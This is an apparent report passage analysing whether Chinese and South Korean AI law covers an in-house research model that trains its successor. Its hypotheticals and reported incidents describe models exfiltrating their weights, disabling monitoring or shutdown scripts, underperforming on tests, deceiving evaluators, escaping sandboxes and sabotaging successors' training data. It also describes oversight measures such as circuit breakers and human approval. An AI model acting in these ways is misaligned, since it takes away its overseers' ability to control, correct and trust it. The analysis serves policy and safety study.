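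The AI measures set no fine. Article 32 refers instead to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law. The first three apply only if the company has also broken a rule in one of them, for example by training M on personal data without a legal basis. If the company has only failed to hold a review, the relevant law is the Science and Technology Progress Law.

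That law treats unethical research more severely than breaches of research management rules. For dangerous or unethical research, Article 112 lets the authorities order a correction, and if the project received public money or produced illegal gains, they must stop it, recover the money and confiscate the gains. In serious cases they publicise the violation, impose other penalties allowed by law, and temporarily bar the organisation from publicly funded research and from applying for related permits. Article 113 covers breaches of management rules, probably including a skipped review. It provides for correction orders, warnings and public criticism, and most of its other sanctions concern public funds.

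A company that trained M with its own money therefore risks little under Article 113 beyond a reprimand and an order to hold the review it missed. A developer that relies on state computing projects or research programmes would have more at stake, and a state-funded laboratory could lose its grants. These sanctions are a sensible way to discipline academics, but they are weakest against the companies most able to pay for large training runs themselves.

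The science ministry's *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定* (2026), its revised rules on research misconduct, also took effect on 20 March 2026. They may be more useful to officials for investigating than for punishing. Investigators can copy technical documents, visit laboratories, check original experimental data and commission repeat tests. The rules apply to companies that carry out research, and the sanctions include suspending or ending the work. But the violations listed for such companies do not include skipping an ethics review, although a catch-all covers "other" violations. Article 47 leaves unethical research to the statutes but lets investigators borrow the procedures in these rules where the law allows. An official could use that article to examine M if someone had given the official a reason to look.

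Under the 2023 measures, any person, including an employee, may report a violation to the organisation or the authorities. The organisation investigates first. If it is itself under suspicion, its supervising department or the provincial science authority investigates instead.

The system is also new in practice. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (9 May 2026) reported that the industry ministry had started a pilot to explore how review should work, in provincial-level regions with national pilot zones for AI. The measures were already binding nationwide. Because the ministry is still working out the procedure, it seems unlikely to begin with its hardest cases. The report's examples of ethical risk were algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence.

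### The AI article of the Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016 and took effect in 2017. On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the law's first amendment, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the 14-article amendment adds Article 20 on AI, raises fines and extends the law's reach abroad.

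Article 20 commits the state to supporting basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, promoting data resources and computing infrastructure, and improving ethical norms, according to the text quoted in HKU's *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025). It also calls for stronger monitoring of risks, according to China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025). CSET, which has translated the amended law, describes the AI additions as language about state support, including for using AI in cybersecurity and making AI programs more secure.

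So the article imposes no duty on M's developer. It doesn't specify a class of model or a condition that would trigger a duty for a company. A ministry could cite it when issuing rules on monitoring AI risks, and those rules might bind companies, but until then the article is mainly a statement of policy. Its main purpose is to help China develop AI, so it is more likely to benefit a laboratory than to restrain one.

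The rest of the law binds companies. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the amendment increased the fines for general cybersecurity duties, such as technical protection and incident handling. These duties apply to M's developer as a network operator. The authorities could penalise the developer for poor security if M escaped through a badly secured server. It would be harder to identify a breach of the law if M did the same damage through permissions that its engineers had properly granted, because the law covers network protection and the failure would lie in how the company judged its model.

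### Reporting an incident in a training run

China's incident-reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to operators that build networks in China, run them or provide services through them, according to the CAC's question-and-answer text, *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025). Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) gives the same scope. The computing cluster on which a company trains M is presumably such a network, so the company can be required to report an incident even if it has no customers.

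Ordinary network operators have four hours to report an incident and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025). A company must report an incident only if it is serious enough. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) stresses that the measures create no new substantive duties, since the duty to report comes from the Cybersecurity Law and related statutes. The measures set out how to classify incidents and how to report them.

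An event must meet three conditions to count as an incident. It must have a cause such as human action, an attack, a vulnerability, a defect or failure in software or hardware, or force majeure. It must harm a network, an information system, or the data and applications in one. It must also have a negative impact on "the nation, society, and economy", in DLA Piper's (2025) translation. The Chinese text separates those three terms with commas, so a negative impact on any one of them may be enough.

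Suppose M deletes a month of experimental results while trying to free up storage. The cause could be a software failure, or human action if an engineer gave M the wrong permissions. The data are damaged, but only the company suffers the loss, and it would be hard to show an effect on society or the economy. So the company probably does not have to report the deletion.

If M instead sends its own weights to a server outside the company, it is less certain that the second condition is met. The original files are intact and the cluster still works, so the company would have to treat the loss of confidentiality as harm to its data, which is a normal way to view a data leak. The third condition depends on how much damage an uncontrolled copy of M could do, which the company may not know within four hours. An attack by M on a hospital's network would clearly qualify, but the definition leaves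 unclear whether M's developer, the hospital or both must report it.

The definition excludes two other events that would matter a great deal to anyone worried about loss of control. A test might show that M can break into well-defended systems, or M might try to disable its monitoring and fail. Neither event would have harmed anything. Under the measures, officials learn about damage that has already occurred, whether a capable model or a burst water pipe caused it.

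Companies do have a reason to report doubtful cases. Linklaters notes that the authorities may reduce or waive liability for an operator that took reasonable protective measures and reported in time. A developer unsure whether it must report an incident involving the weights might therefore prefer an unnecessary report to a late one. The report would still concern a security incident, and the authorities would learn only as much about M as was needed to explain it.

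### A general AI law

China regulates AI mainly through separate rules for different uses. 解, 任 and 周 describe departmental rules for different AI applications, issued under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. They judge that this system had largely taken shape by 2026. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) presents the Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI as part of a shift towards a more sector-specific approach.

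That approach makes internal research models less likely to be covered. Rules for recommendation feeds, synthetic media or AI companions are based on a product and its users, and M has neither. A general statute could instead be based on a model's abilities or the act of developing it, but it might not be. If its drafters copied the scope clause of the generative AI measures, M would fall outside the new law too. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law appears to have a wider scope, but it is a proposal with no legal force.

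## Loss of control and self-improvement in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

China's binding AI rules barely address the risk that a model escapes human control, and none targets a model that helps build its successor. The main official text on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding technical document. Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025 and describes a future AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026 and is more explicit about self-improvement, so version 2.0 alone no longer shows the official position.

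### Who wrote it and what force it has

CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the drafting of version 2.0 with AI institutions, research institutes and companies. The centre worked under the guidance of the CAC, and the result is a technical document of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, says the Chinese government drafted the framework. The difference is small in practice, because CNCERT/CC and TC260 are both under the CAC, as Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They add that the acknowledgements name Alibaba and Huawei alongside leading laboratories and universities.

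Because the framework is soft law, M's developer could ignore all of it without breaking the law, unless another rule required the same thing.

The framework has a wider scope than the generative AI measures. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) distinguishes the developers of models and algorithms from service providers and users, and assigns safety responsibilities to each. Its intended readers therefore include companies with nothing on the market.

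### What the drafters wrote about loss of control

Version 2.0 sorts nearly thirty risks into three classes. Inherent risks, such as false output, come from the technology itself. Application risks, such as deepfakes, come from its use. Derivative risks, such as lost jobs and energy demand, are wider effects on society and the environment.

*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes in English the framework's passage on loss of control, which concerns the future. The drafters cannot rule out "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence", after which AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek power. This would create a risk of AI "vying with humanity for control".

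Some of these elements are more useful to a developer than others. Engineers can check whether M has copied its weights to another server or obtained computing power that nobody assigned to it. They have no accepted test for self-awareness, and M could do either of those things without being self-aware. The "leap" comes closest to self-improvement, but the passage gives no cause for it and doesn't mention automated AI research. Human researchers might produce a leap, or M might do so by finding a better training method.

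Jiang presents this passage among the derivative risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a briefing from a European standards project in China, links this class of risks to large-scale adoption of AI. The class fits M poorly, because M could copy its weights in its first week of use even though nobody outside the company has adopted it.

The framework also uses "loss of control" in another sense, when it warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger here is that terrorists learn about these weapons from a model, which may be doing what its user asks. Counting how often the phrase appears will therefore overstate how much of the text concerns AI that escapes its developers' control.

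The Chinese literature has no established definition of loss of control for AI either, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The glossary describes two senses of the ordinary word 失控 (loss of control): a thing stops working according to set rules or human wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. If M breaks a company rule and an engineer shuts it down a minute later, that is loss of control only in the first sense. A binding rule would have to specify which of these a developer must prevent or report.

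### What changed from version 1.0, and again in version 3.0

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024. The framework's stated purpose was to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote coordination among governments, companies and other bodies, according to the English text reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which carries reporting by Reuters, compares the two versions of the framework. Version 1.0 already included the loss-of-control scenario, with AI obtaining resources, replicating itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. Version 2.0 added the sudden leap in intelligence and a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It also added an appendix on trustworthy AI, which lists human control first.

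| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent and application | Adds derivative risks | Same three |
| Loss of control | A possible future scenario | Same scenario, now after a sudden leap in intelligence, plus a governance principle | Principle kept, with a new emphasis on AI agents |
| Self-improvement | Not part of the scenario | At most implied by the "leap" | Described in the preface as a trend already visible |
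| Grading | The idea of grading AI systems | Three factors and five levels of risk | Same three factors |
| Safety guidelines | By type of organisation or user | By stage of the life cycle | By stage, plus an appendix on agents |

Accounts differ on whether version 1.0 had a separate class for derivative risks. Geopolitechs lists it as one of three classes in that version, while SESEC and Jiang treat it as a 2025 addition. Both accounts can be partly right, because version 1.0 already contained some of the concerns that version 2.0 put under the new heading.

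In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called version 2.0 a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. That overstates the change, since version 2.0 took most of its central scenario from the previous year's version and was still non-binding. The more practical change was to organize the guidelines by stage of an AI system's life, from research to use, instead of by type of party. This gave research and development its own recommendations.

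Version 3.0 made a bigger change to the language on self-improvement. Its preface says AI already shows a self-accelerating trend in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Version 2.0, a year earlier, said only that the leap could not be ruled out. The new preface also calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of development will exceed what people can foresee and control, but this passage asks nothing specific of developers.

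Version 3.0 lists the risks more concretely. Its inherent risks of models include behaviour that departs from what the developer expected: taking system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. A text box cites industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example resembles the July 2026 intrusion into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also bypassed a British testing sandbox in August.

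M could do any of this during ordinary experiments, without being offered to the public, becoming self-aware or making a leap in intelligence. This part of version 3.0 is therefore more useful to M's developer than the dramatic scenario in version 2.0.

### Recommendations for research and development

Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in the life-cycle guidelines of version 2.0, spread over research and development, deployment, operation and use. Its example from the research stage is a way to roll a model back to an earlier version. Other parts of the document contain further measures that a developer would have to carry out, at least partly, before release:

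- Exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training.
- Use adversarial training, which exposes a model to hostile inputs so that it learns to resist them.
- Make the model's workings easier to explain.
- Assess how flaws in foundation models and open-source models spread to the models built on them.
- Align the model with human values.
- Build human control into critical stages, so that people keep the final decision.
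- Provide "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

The governance measures also include ethics review, which other Chinese rules make binding for some research.

Version 3.0 gives more space to applications than to research. One of its four sets of guidelines covers research and development, and the other three cover building, running and using applications. The research guidelines fill about two of the nine pages in the Chinese text. The appendix on agents is another nine pages, and some of it may be relevant to M, which works as an agent whenever it starts its own test runs.

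### What would fit M

Human control at critical stages suits M well if the developer chooses the right stages. Obvious candidates for human approval are launching a large training run, changing M's permissions and adding M's code to the system that trains its successor. Waiting for approval would slow M down, and much of its value lies in working through the night without waiting for anyone. Engineers might also approve hundreds of changes without reading them, in which case people would keep the final decision only formally.

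A circuit breaker also fits, but it has to stop the jobs M has started as well as M itself. If M has started forty experiments on the company's cluster, ending M's session leaves them running. M must also be unable to alter the switch, since the models in version 3.0's text box altered the scripts meant to shut them down.

Version rollback is of limited use for M because it addresses harm only in the model being rolled back, and M's purpose is to change other models. The developer can restore last month's copy of M in minutes, but if M spent that month writing training code and generating data for its successor, that work stays in the successor. To undo it, the developer would need a record of everything M contributed and might have to restart the training run.

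The recommendation on flaws that spread from foundation models comes closer to this problem. Its drafters had open models in mind, because a defect in a base model passes to everyone who adapts it. Inside a single company, M's defects could similarly pass to the successor it helped train, even if the successor uses none of M's weights. Sheehan and Singer call the recommendation unsatisfying because it does little more than call for stronger assessment. It at least suggests a useful test for M's developer, which is to check the successor for M's known faults.

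Version 3.0 directly covers one part of this, the use of M as a source of training text. It lists faulty synthetic data as a risk because mixing unscreened synthetic data into training can make errors build up and eventually degrade the model. This entry concerns poor quality, while data poisoning is treated separately and attributed to attackers. A developer that follows the text literally would therefore screen M's output for mistakes but might not look for deliberate sabotage by M.

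Several recommendations assume a deployed application but can still help M's developer. Geopolitechs cites vulnerability checks on third-party tools as an example for the deployment stage, and logging and watermarking as examples for the operation stage. M may call outside tools from its first day, and without logs nobody can reconstruct what it did overnight. Watermarks, which normally help outsiders recognise AI output, could help the company's engineers find M's text in the successor's training data. The advice to users against entering sensitive data or relying too heavily on AI seems written for customers, but engineers could also rely too heavily on M and stop checking the code it writes.

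A developer that takes the framework seriously can therefore use it to put together a reasonable safety plan for M. The developer would have to adopt measures meant for stages that M has not reached, and extend others to cover everything M produces as well as M itself.

### How the framework would grade M

Version 2.0 grades risk by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The five grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The method is still general, and sector regulators are expected to adapt it.

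M would probably score high on intelligence, since it is stronger than anything the company sells. Scale is harder to judge because it could mean the number of users or the amount of work done. M has only a few hundred users, all engineers, while the chatbot has millions of customers, but thousands of copies of M may be running at once. The setting could make M look harmless, because writing code in an office seems less dangerous than advising hospital patients or controlling a power station.

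M could therefore appear safer than the older, weaker chatbot on two of the three factors. Its grade would reflect its intelligence if the highest factor set the grade, but an average could hide it. Whoever turns this method into a standard will have to choose between these rules, and the choice matters more for internal research models than for most products, whose ability and scale usually rise together. It is also unclear which sector's regulator would adapt the grades for AI research, though the industry ministry, which handles ethics review, is the most likely.

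### Standards and policies that followed

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 was released, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classification and grading, whose title SESEC gives as *Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. The word "Application" suggests that the drafters are thinking of products, although a company could also describe its own use of M as an application of AI to software development.

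Other documents from the committee are also about services and applications. In September 2025, TC260 published a guide to emergencies in generative AI services, which sorts incidents into four levels and is summarised in Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Providers should report the more serious incidents, such as large data leaks or grave violations of socialist values, at once if five occur within 24 hours, more than 10,000 users are affected or the incident may harm society. The guide is written for service providers and would do little for an accident in a training run. TC260's draft *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a practice guide released for comment in January, covers the safety of AI applications. Its drafters include organisations that mainly use AI, namely two state banks and data centres that serve the health, transport and education ministries.

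Official policy on AI agents addresses loss of control more directly. In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final decision. Both ideas resemble the human control and circuit breakers in version 2.0, but this does not prove that they came from the framework. Outlook India calls the document both a policy and rules, so its legal force is unclear.

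China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, says it would be the first of its kind in the world. Unlike the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025, it would bind companies directly. This is the clearest case so far of loss of control moving from guidance towards law. The standard concerns what agents do, and there is no sign yet of a similar one for AI that trains other AI.

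### A preview of binding rules or a statement of concern

Sheehan and Singer read version 2.0 mainly as a plan for Chinese regulators and standards bodies. They expect China to turn it into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States has with a similar framework from its standards institute. Besides the labelling standards, they point to its release at a domestic cybersecurity week, although a UN meeting the following week would have offered a foreign audience. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, likewise records that version 1.0 applies mainly to the private sector.

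The framework may also influence regulators before any standard exists. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that version 3.0 is not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies and that following it can earn users' trust. Both incentives are weak for M, since regulators and customers may not know that it exists.

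The more sceptical reading also has good evidence behind it. Geopolitechs describes the CAC as cautious about new binding law since its generative AI rules, and sees the yearly framework as a way for the CAC to keep its influence. The framework is also useful to diplomats, whether or not it changes anything inside Chinese laboratories. Each version so far has an official English text. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman cited version 3.0 the day after it appeared, while answering questions about warnings from American AI researchers.

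Version 3.0 also favours research. Its first priority is to promote AI innovation, and it calls for tolerance towards research and development, with supervised trials that leave room for mistakes, while setting firm limits on dangers to national security and human survival. A rule that slowed all in-house research would be hard to reconcile with the first priority, so binding rules seem more likely to limit particular behaviour, such as breaking out of a sandbox.

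Past regulation supports the same expectation. Sheehan and Singer observe that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and employment as secondary concerns. The labelling standards were therefore an easy case. They show that TC260 can act quickly on a subject the government already regulates, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so on one the government does not. Even a finished standard might have limited effect. The summary in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a translation of GB/T 45654-2025, questions whether officials can enforce its stricter measures, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

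Since then, official attention to loss of control has grown. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In August, a senior foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. These statements suggest that the framework's language reflects real concern and was not written just for foreign readers.

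The framework therefore looks like a preview of binding rules for agents, but the case for expecting such rules for in-house research is much weaker. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a Chinese approach built on developers' obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and notes that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. Such monitors could see M at work, whereas outside testers usually see only the models a company gives them.

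Whether the mandatory standard covers M will depend largely on how it defines an agent. If it defines agents by capabilities such as planning tasks and using tools, M could fall under the standard as soon as it starts an experiment by itself. If it covers only agents that a company supplies to others, M will stay outside it for the same reason it stays outside the 2023 measures.

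## Who counts as an AI business operator under South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, does not require a service to be offered to the public before it applies, as China's generative AI measures do. A developer can come under the Act by supplying a model to a single business customer. But the Act places its duties on AI business operators, and a company becomes one by providing AI to someone. The difficult question for M is whether the Act covers a model that its developer never provides to anyone.

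Most of the Act promotes AI. In the article list published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), 17 articles concern technology and industry, including support for start-ups, data centres and research institutes, and ten concern ethics and trust. The duties on companies are in those ten articles and cover transparency, the safety of models trained with very large amounts of compute, and "high-impact" AI. High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights and are used in listed areas, such as energy, health care, hiring and lending.

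An enforcement decree adds binding detail to the Act, and the science ministry has published five guidelines to explain the rest. The guideline on high-impact AI, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, came out on the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology released guidelines on obligations* (2026). It states that it has no legal force of its own, so a court could depart from it, but companies have little other official guidance on the definitions.

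### The two kinds of operator

Under Article 2(7), an AI business operator is a corporation, organisation, individual or state body that does business related to the AI industry as an AI developer, an AI-using business operator, or both. An AI developer "develops and provides" AI. An AI-using business operator provides AI products or services using AI that a developer has provided.

The Korean definition of a developer, 인공지능을 개발하여 제공하는 자 ("one who develops and provides AI"), has one object for both verbs, so it most naturally means that a developer provides the same AI it developed. The Act does not define "provide", and the definition does not mention payment or the public.

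Shin & Kim cite Naver and OpenAI as examples of developers, and cite Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on a foundation model, as an example of an AI-using operator. A YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora is a user and has no duties under the Act. A film company that puts AI-generated images in a film is also a user, because its audience receives a film, not an AI service.

Eichen (2026), writing for the privacy association IAPP, explains that "develop" includes modifying an existing system in a way that significantly affects its performance. A company that pays someone else to build a system can also count as its developer if it has enough control over the design. So M's company would have developed M even if it had started from another firm's open model and retrained it heavily. The company would still have to provide M to meet the rest of the definition.

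CCIA (2025), a technology-industry association, said in its comments on the draft decree that the term for AI businesses was too broad and that the drafters had applied it inconsistently. It wanted the ministry to separate the duties of companies that build and supply AI from those of companies that put it into services for end users. A company that builds AI but does not supply it to anyone fits neither group well.

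### Where the Act applies

Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. It excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence or security, in the categories the decree specifies, but it does not exclude research. To stay outside the Act, M's developer therefore has to argue that it is not an operator or that an operator's duties do not extend to M.

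If an American company's chatbot has users in Korea, the Act applies to the company as the chatbot's provider. If the company runs M in a California data centre, M's experiments don't directly affect anyone in Korea. They may affect Korean users later, when the company releases a chatbot that M helped to train, but the Act applies to providing that chatbot anyway.

Foreign operators without a Korean address must appoint a representative if they meet any one of three thresholds. Eichen gives these as total annual revenue above 1 trillion won, AI service revenue above 10 billion won, or at least one million daily users in Korea. The requirement applies only to operators, and a foreign laboratory that sells nothing would be unlikely to meet any of the thresholds.

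### Why M may be outside the Act

Most of the operator's duties begin when it provides something. The wording varies between articles:

| Article | What the operator must do | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Tell users in advance that a product or service runs on AI | It intends to provide a product or service that uses high-impact or generative AI |
| 31(2) | Label output as AI-generated | It provides generative AI, or a product or service that uses it |
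| 31(3) | Disclose that realistic sound, images or video came from AI | It provides such output |
| 34(1) | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, supervise the system and keep records | It provides high-impact AI, or a product or service that uses it |
| 35(1) | Try to assess effects on fundamental rights in advance | It provides a product or service that uses high-impact AI |
| 32 | Manage safety risks | The system's training compute reaches the threshold |

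The first five rows don't apply to M during its six months in-house. M is generative AI because it generates code and text, but its developer provides neither M nor a service that runs on it. M would not be high-impact AI even if Article 34 applied to in-house systems, because writing training code is not one of the listed high-impact areas. M would become high-impact AI if the company also used it to screen job applicants.

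Article 32 is the exception, because it identifies the systems it covers by their training compute. Shin & Kim's overview of the Act nevertheless describes all its rules as applying when an operator provides high-impact, generative or high-performance AI. The firm says this in one line of a summary and doesn't argue for it, but it suggests that Korean lawyers readily read the whole Act as applying only when an operator provides AI.

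The ministry's guidelines may also help M's developer. Eichen reports that they exclude "internal use for experimentation, testing or reference purposes", which on its own seems to describe M well. But the phrase appears in Eichen's account of AI-using operators, the companies that work with somebody else's AI, so it may mean only that a company does not become an operator by trying out a purchased model. M's developer built M itself, and Eichen mentions no similar exclusion for developers.

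It is also unclear whether M's work is "experimentation" in the sense the ministry intended. A company experiments with a model to decide whether the model is useful. M's company made that decision months ago and now relies on M every day to run experiments on other models. An official could treat this as ordinary business use, which the exclusion does not mention.

### Why M may be covered

The best argument for covering M is that the company is already an operator, because it developed the chatbot and provides it to the public, which makes it an AI developer. Article 2(7) defines an operator as a kind of person and doesn't limit that status to the product that qualifies the person. On this company-based reading, a duty that applies to "operators" without mentioning whether the system is provided to others, as in Article 32, covers every system the operator has that meets the duty's other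 conditions. M would still need enough training compute to be covered, but the company wouldn't need to provide it to customers.

The Act's list of high-impact uses gives some support to the view that the Act covers in-house use. The list includes hiring and loan decisions, which companies often make with tools that applicants never see. If in-house use were always outside the Act, an employer that built its own screening tool would have no duties under it, while a vendor selling the same tool would have several. The legislature may not have wanted that result, but its use of "provide" in the articles on high-impact AI suggests a narrower reading.

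The Act's exclusion for AI "developed and used" for defence or security is a smaller clue. It doesn't mention provision, which suggests that the Act might otherwise apply to AI that someone only develops and uses. But armed forces buy many of their systems from contractors, who do provide AI, so the exclusion would have a purpose even if the Act never covered purely internal models.

One answer in the ministry's guideline also suggests that it interprets "provision" loosely. Asked whether a company that buys a system and "simply operates" it needs a risk plan, the ministry replies that AI-using operators need one too. The answer does not specify whether the company serves customers with the system or uses it only for its own work. If the answer covers companies that use the system only for their own work, the ministry already treats some in-house users as operators, at least when the AI is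 high-impact.

The guideline and Shin & Kim both classify companies by what they do with a particular AI, which counts against the company-based reading. The film company is a user of the tool that makes its images. If it also sold an AI editing app, it would be an operator for that app, but it would be odd if selling the app turned its films into AI services. By the same logic, the company behind M is a developer only with respect to the chatbot until it provides M.

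The model-based reading is clearly right for the duties that depend on provision, because those articles specify what the operator must provide. The choice is less clear for Article 32. The definition favours the model-based reading, but the article's own wording favours the company-based one, and the article also deals with risks that can arise before release. The ministry's safety guideline addresses which systems and companies the Article 32 duty covers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI* (2026).

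### The exemption for internal business

According to an article by the law firm Lee & Ko (Chambers, 2025), Article 22(4) of the September 2025 draft enforcement decree lifted the transparency duties for AI systems used solely for the operator's internal business and for products or services that obviously run on AI.

Article 23 of the final decree covers transparency. Eichen's account of the final rules mentions the exemption for obvious AI but not the one for internal business. The draft is therefore better evidence of what the ministry wanted in 2025 than of what the decree now provides.

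If the exemption is in force, it spares M's developer a nearly pointless duty, because engineers who type instructions to M know that it is an AI, and nobody needs a label on code that never leaves the company. The exemption's limit to "solely" internal use matters more. M's use remains internal while it writes training code, even if that code is later used to train a public chatbot. If customer-service staff started sending M's draft replies to customers, the use would no longer be solely internal, and the company would have to check whether it was now providing generative output.

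The exemption may matter more as evidence of how the drafters understood the Act. Its presence in the draft suggests that an operator might otherwise have had transparency duties for a system used only by its own staff, since a system outside the Act would need no exemption. The exemption covers only transparency, so a company could not use it to avoid Article 32.

That inference has limits, because the exemption also makes sense on a narrow reading. An employer that gives its staff an assistant built on a purchased model arguably provides them with an AI service. The drafters may have wanted to spare such employers from notifying their own staff, or just to reassure companies that asked. PwC made a similar point about the in-house exemption in China's measures.

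### The loan-screening problem

Korean lawyers were still debating the issue ten months after the Act took effect. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026) reports that Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee criticised the word "provide" at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November.

Kang's example was a financial company that builds an AI system and uses it to decide on loans. The company could argue that it is not a developer, because it doesn't provide the AI to anyone, and not an AI-using operator either, because it built the AI itself and sells loans rather than AI. It might then conclude that it doesn't have to tell applicants about the AI. Applicants who don't know that an AI assessed them have little chance of contesting the result or seeking redress.

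Kang argued that the text leaves room to interpret in-house AI as exempt, that this interpretation does not fit reality, and that the government should clarify who is an operator and what duties follow. According to Eichen, the duty to notify people appears to apply when an operator uses a high-impact system to provide a service, even if customers never deal with the AI. That reading would close part of the gap, but it helps loan applicants only if the lender is an operator, which Kang's hypothetical lender would deny.

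M's developer could make the same argument as the lender, and its case would be stronger because M makes no decisions about customers. If the legislature responded to Kang's example by extending the Act to companies that use their own AI for high-impact decisions, the Act would cover lenders and employers but not M's developer. If it instead removed the requirement to provide AI from the definition of a developer, M's company would be an operator from the day it developed M. Kang's concern for applicants supports the first change much more than the second.

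Another speaker, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service, discussed AI agents, which are closer to M. Jeong suggested deciding in advance which tasks need human approval before an agent carries them out, and keeping records that investigators could use to reconstruct an accident. Both would be useful for a model that starts its own training runs. Jeong also warned against making new rules without first studying their costs, so there was little sign at the seminar of an early change that would cover internal research models.

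### Four companies and one model

Suppose first that M belongs to a start-up that has raised money and trained M. Its engineers use M every day, but it has never provided AI to anyone, so it is not a developer under Article 2(7). It is not an AI-using operator either, because it offers no AI product or service. The definition of an AI business operator requires one of these two roles in addition to being in the AI business, so the start-up owes no operator's duties for M, even if M passes the compute threshold. A Korean laboratory that followed Safe Superintelligence's announced plan to sell nothing before its final product could stay in this position for years.

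If the start-up sold a small translation model while keeping M in-house, it would become an operator. On the company-based reading, any duty that does not depend on provision would then apply to M, even though M would be no more dangerous than before.

The second company already runs a public chatbot, as in the main example, so it is an operator. The transparency and high-impact duties do not cover M while it stays in-house, though the compute-based safety duty might if M is large enough. The company should still keep good records. Under the ministry's technical notice, quoted in the guideline, an operator of high-impact AI must follow its risk plan through the whole life cycle, which the guideline says includes development. If the company later sold M to hospitals for diagnosis, it would need to account for risks from M's design, data and training, and that would be hard to do well without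 notes from when M was an internal tool.

A third company shares M with an affiliate in the same business group. Neither the definitions nor the ministry's answers in the guideline mention affiliates, so the result depends on the ordinary meaning of "provide". The affiliate is a separate corporation, and the Act requires neither payment nor a public offer, so giving the affiliate's staff access to M looks like providing AI. The company would then be a developer of M even if it supplied M to no one else. This threshold is much lower than in China, where supplying a model to another company for internal use probably does not trigger the generative AI measures.

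The company could reply that the group works as one business and that M never left it. The exemption in the draft decree does little to support this argument, because it refers to the internal business of the operator, not of its group. There is a better defence if the affiliate commissioned M and controlled its design. The affiliate may then count as M's developer, and a developer that uses its own model in-house does not provide it to anyone. A group that wants to stay outside the Act therefore has reason to put the laboratory and M's users in the same company.

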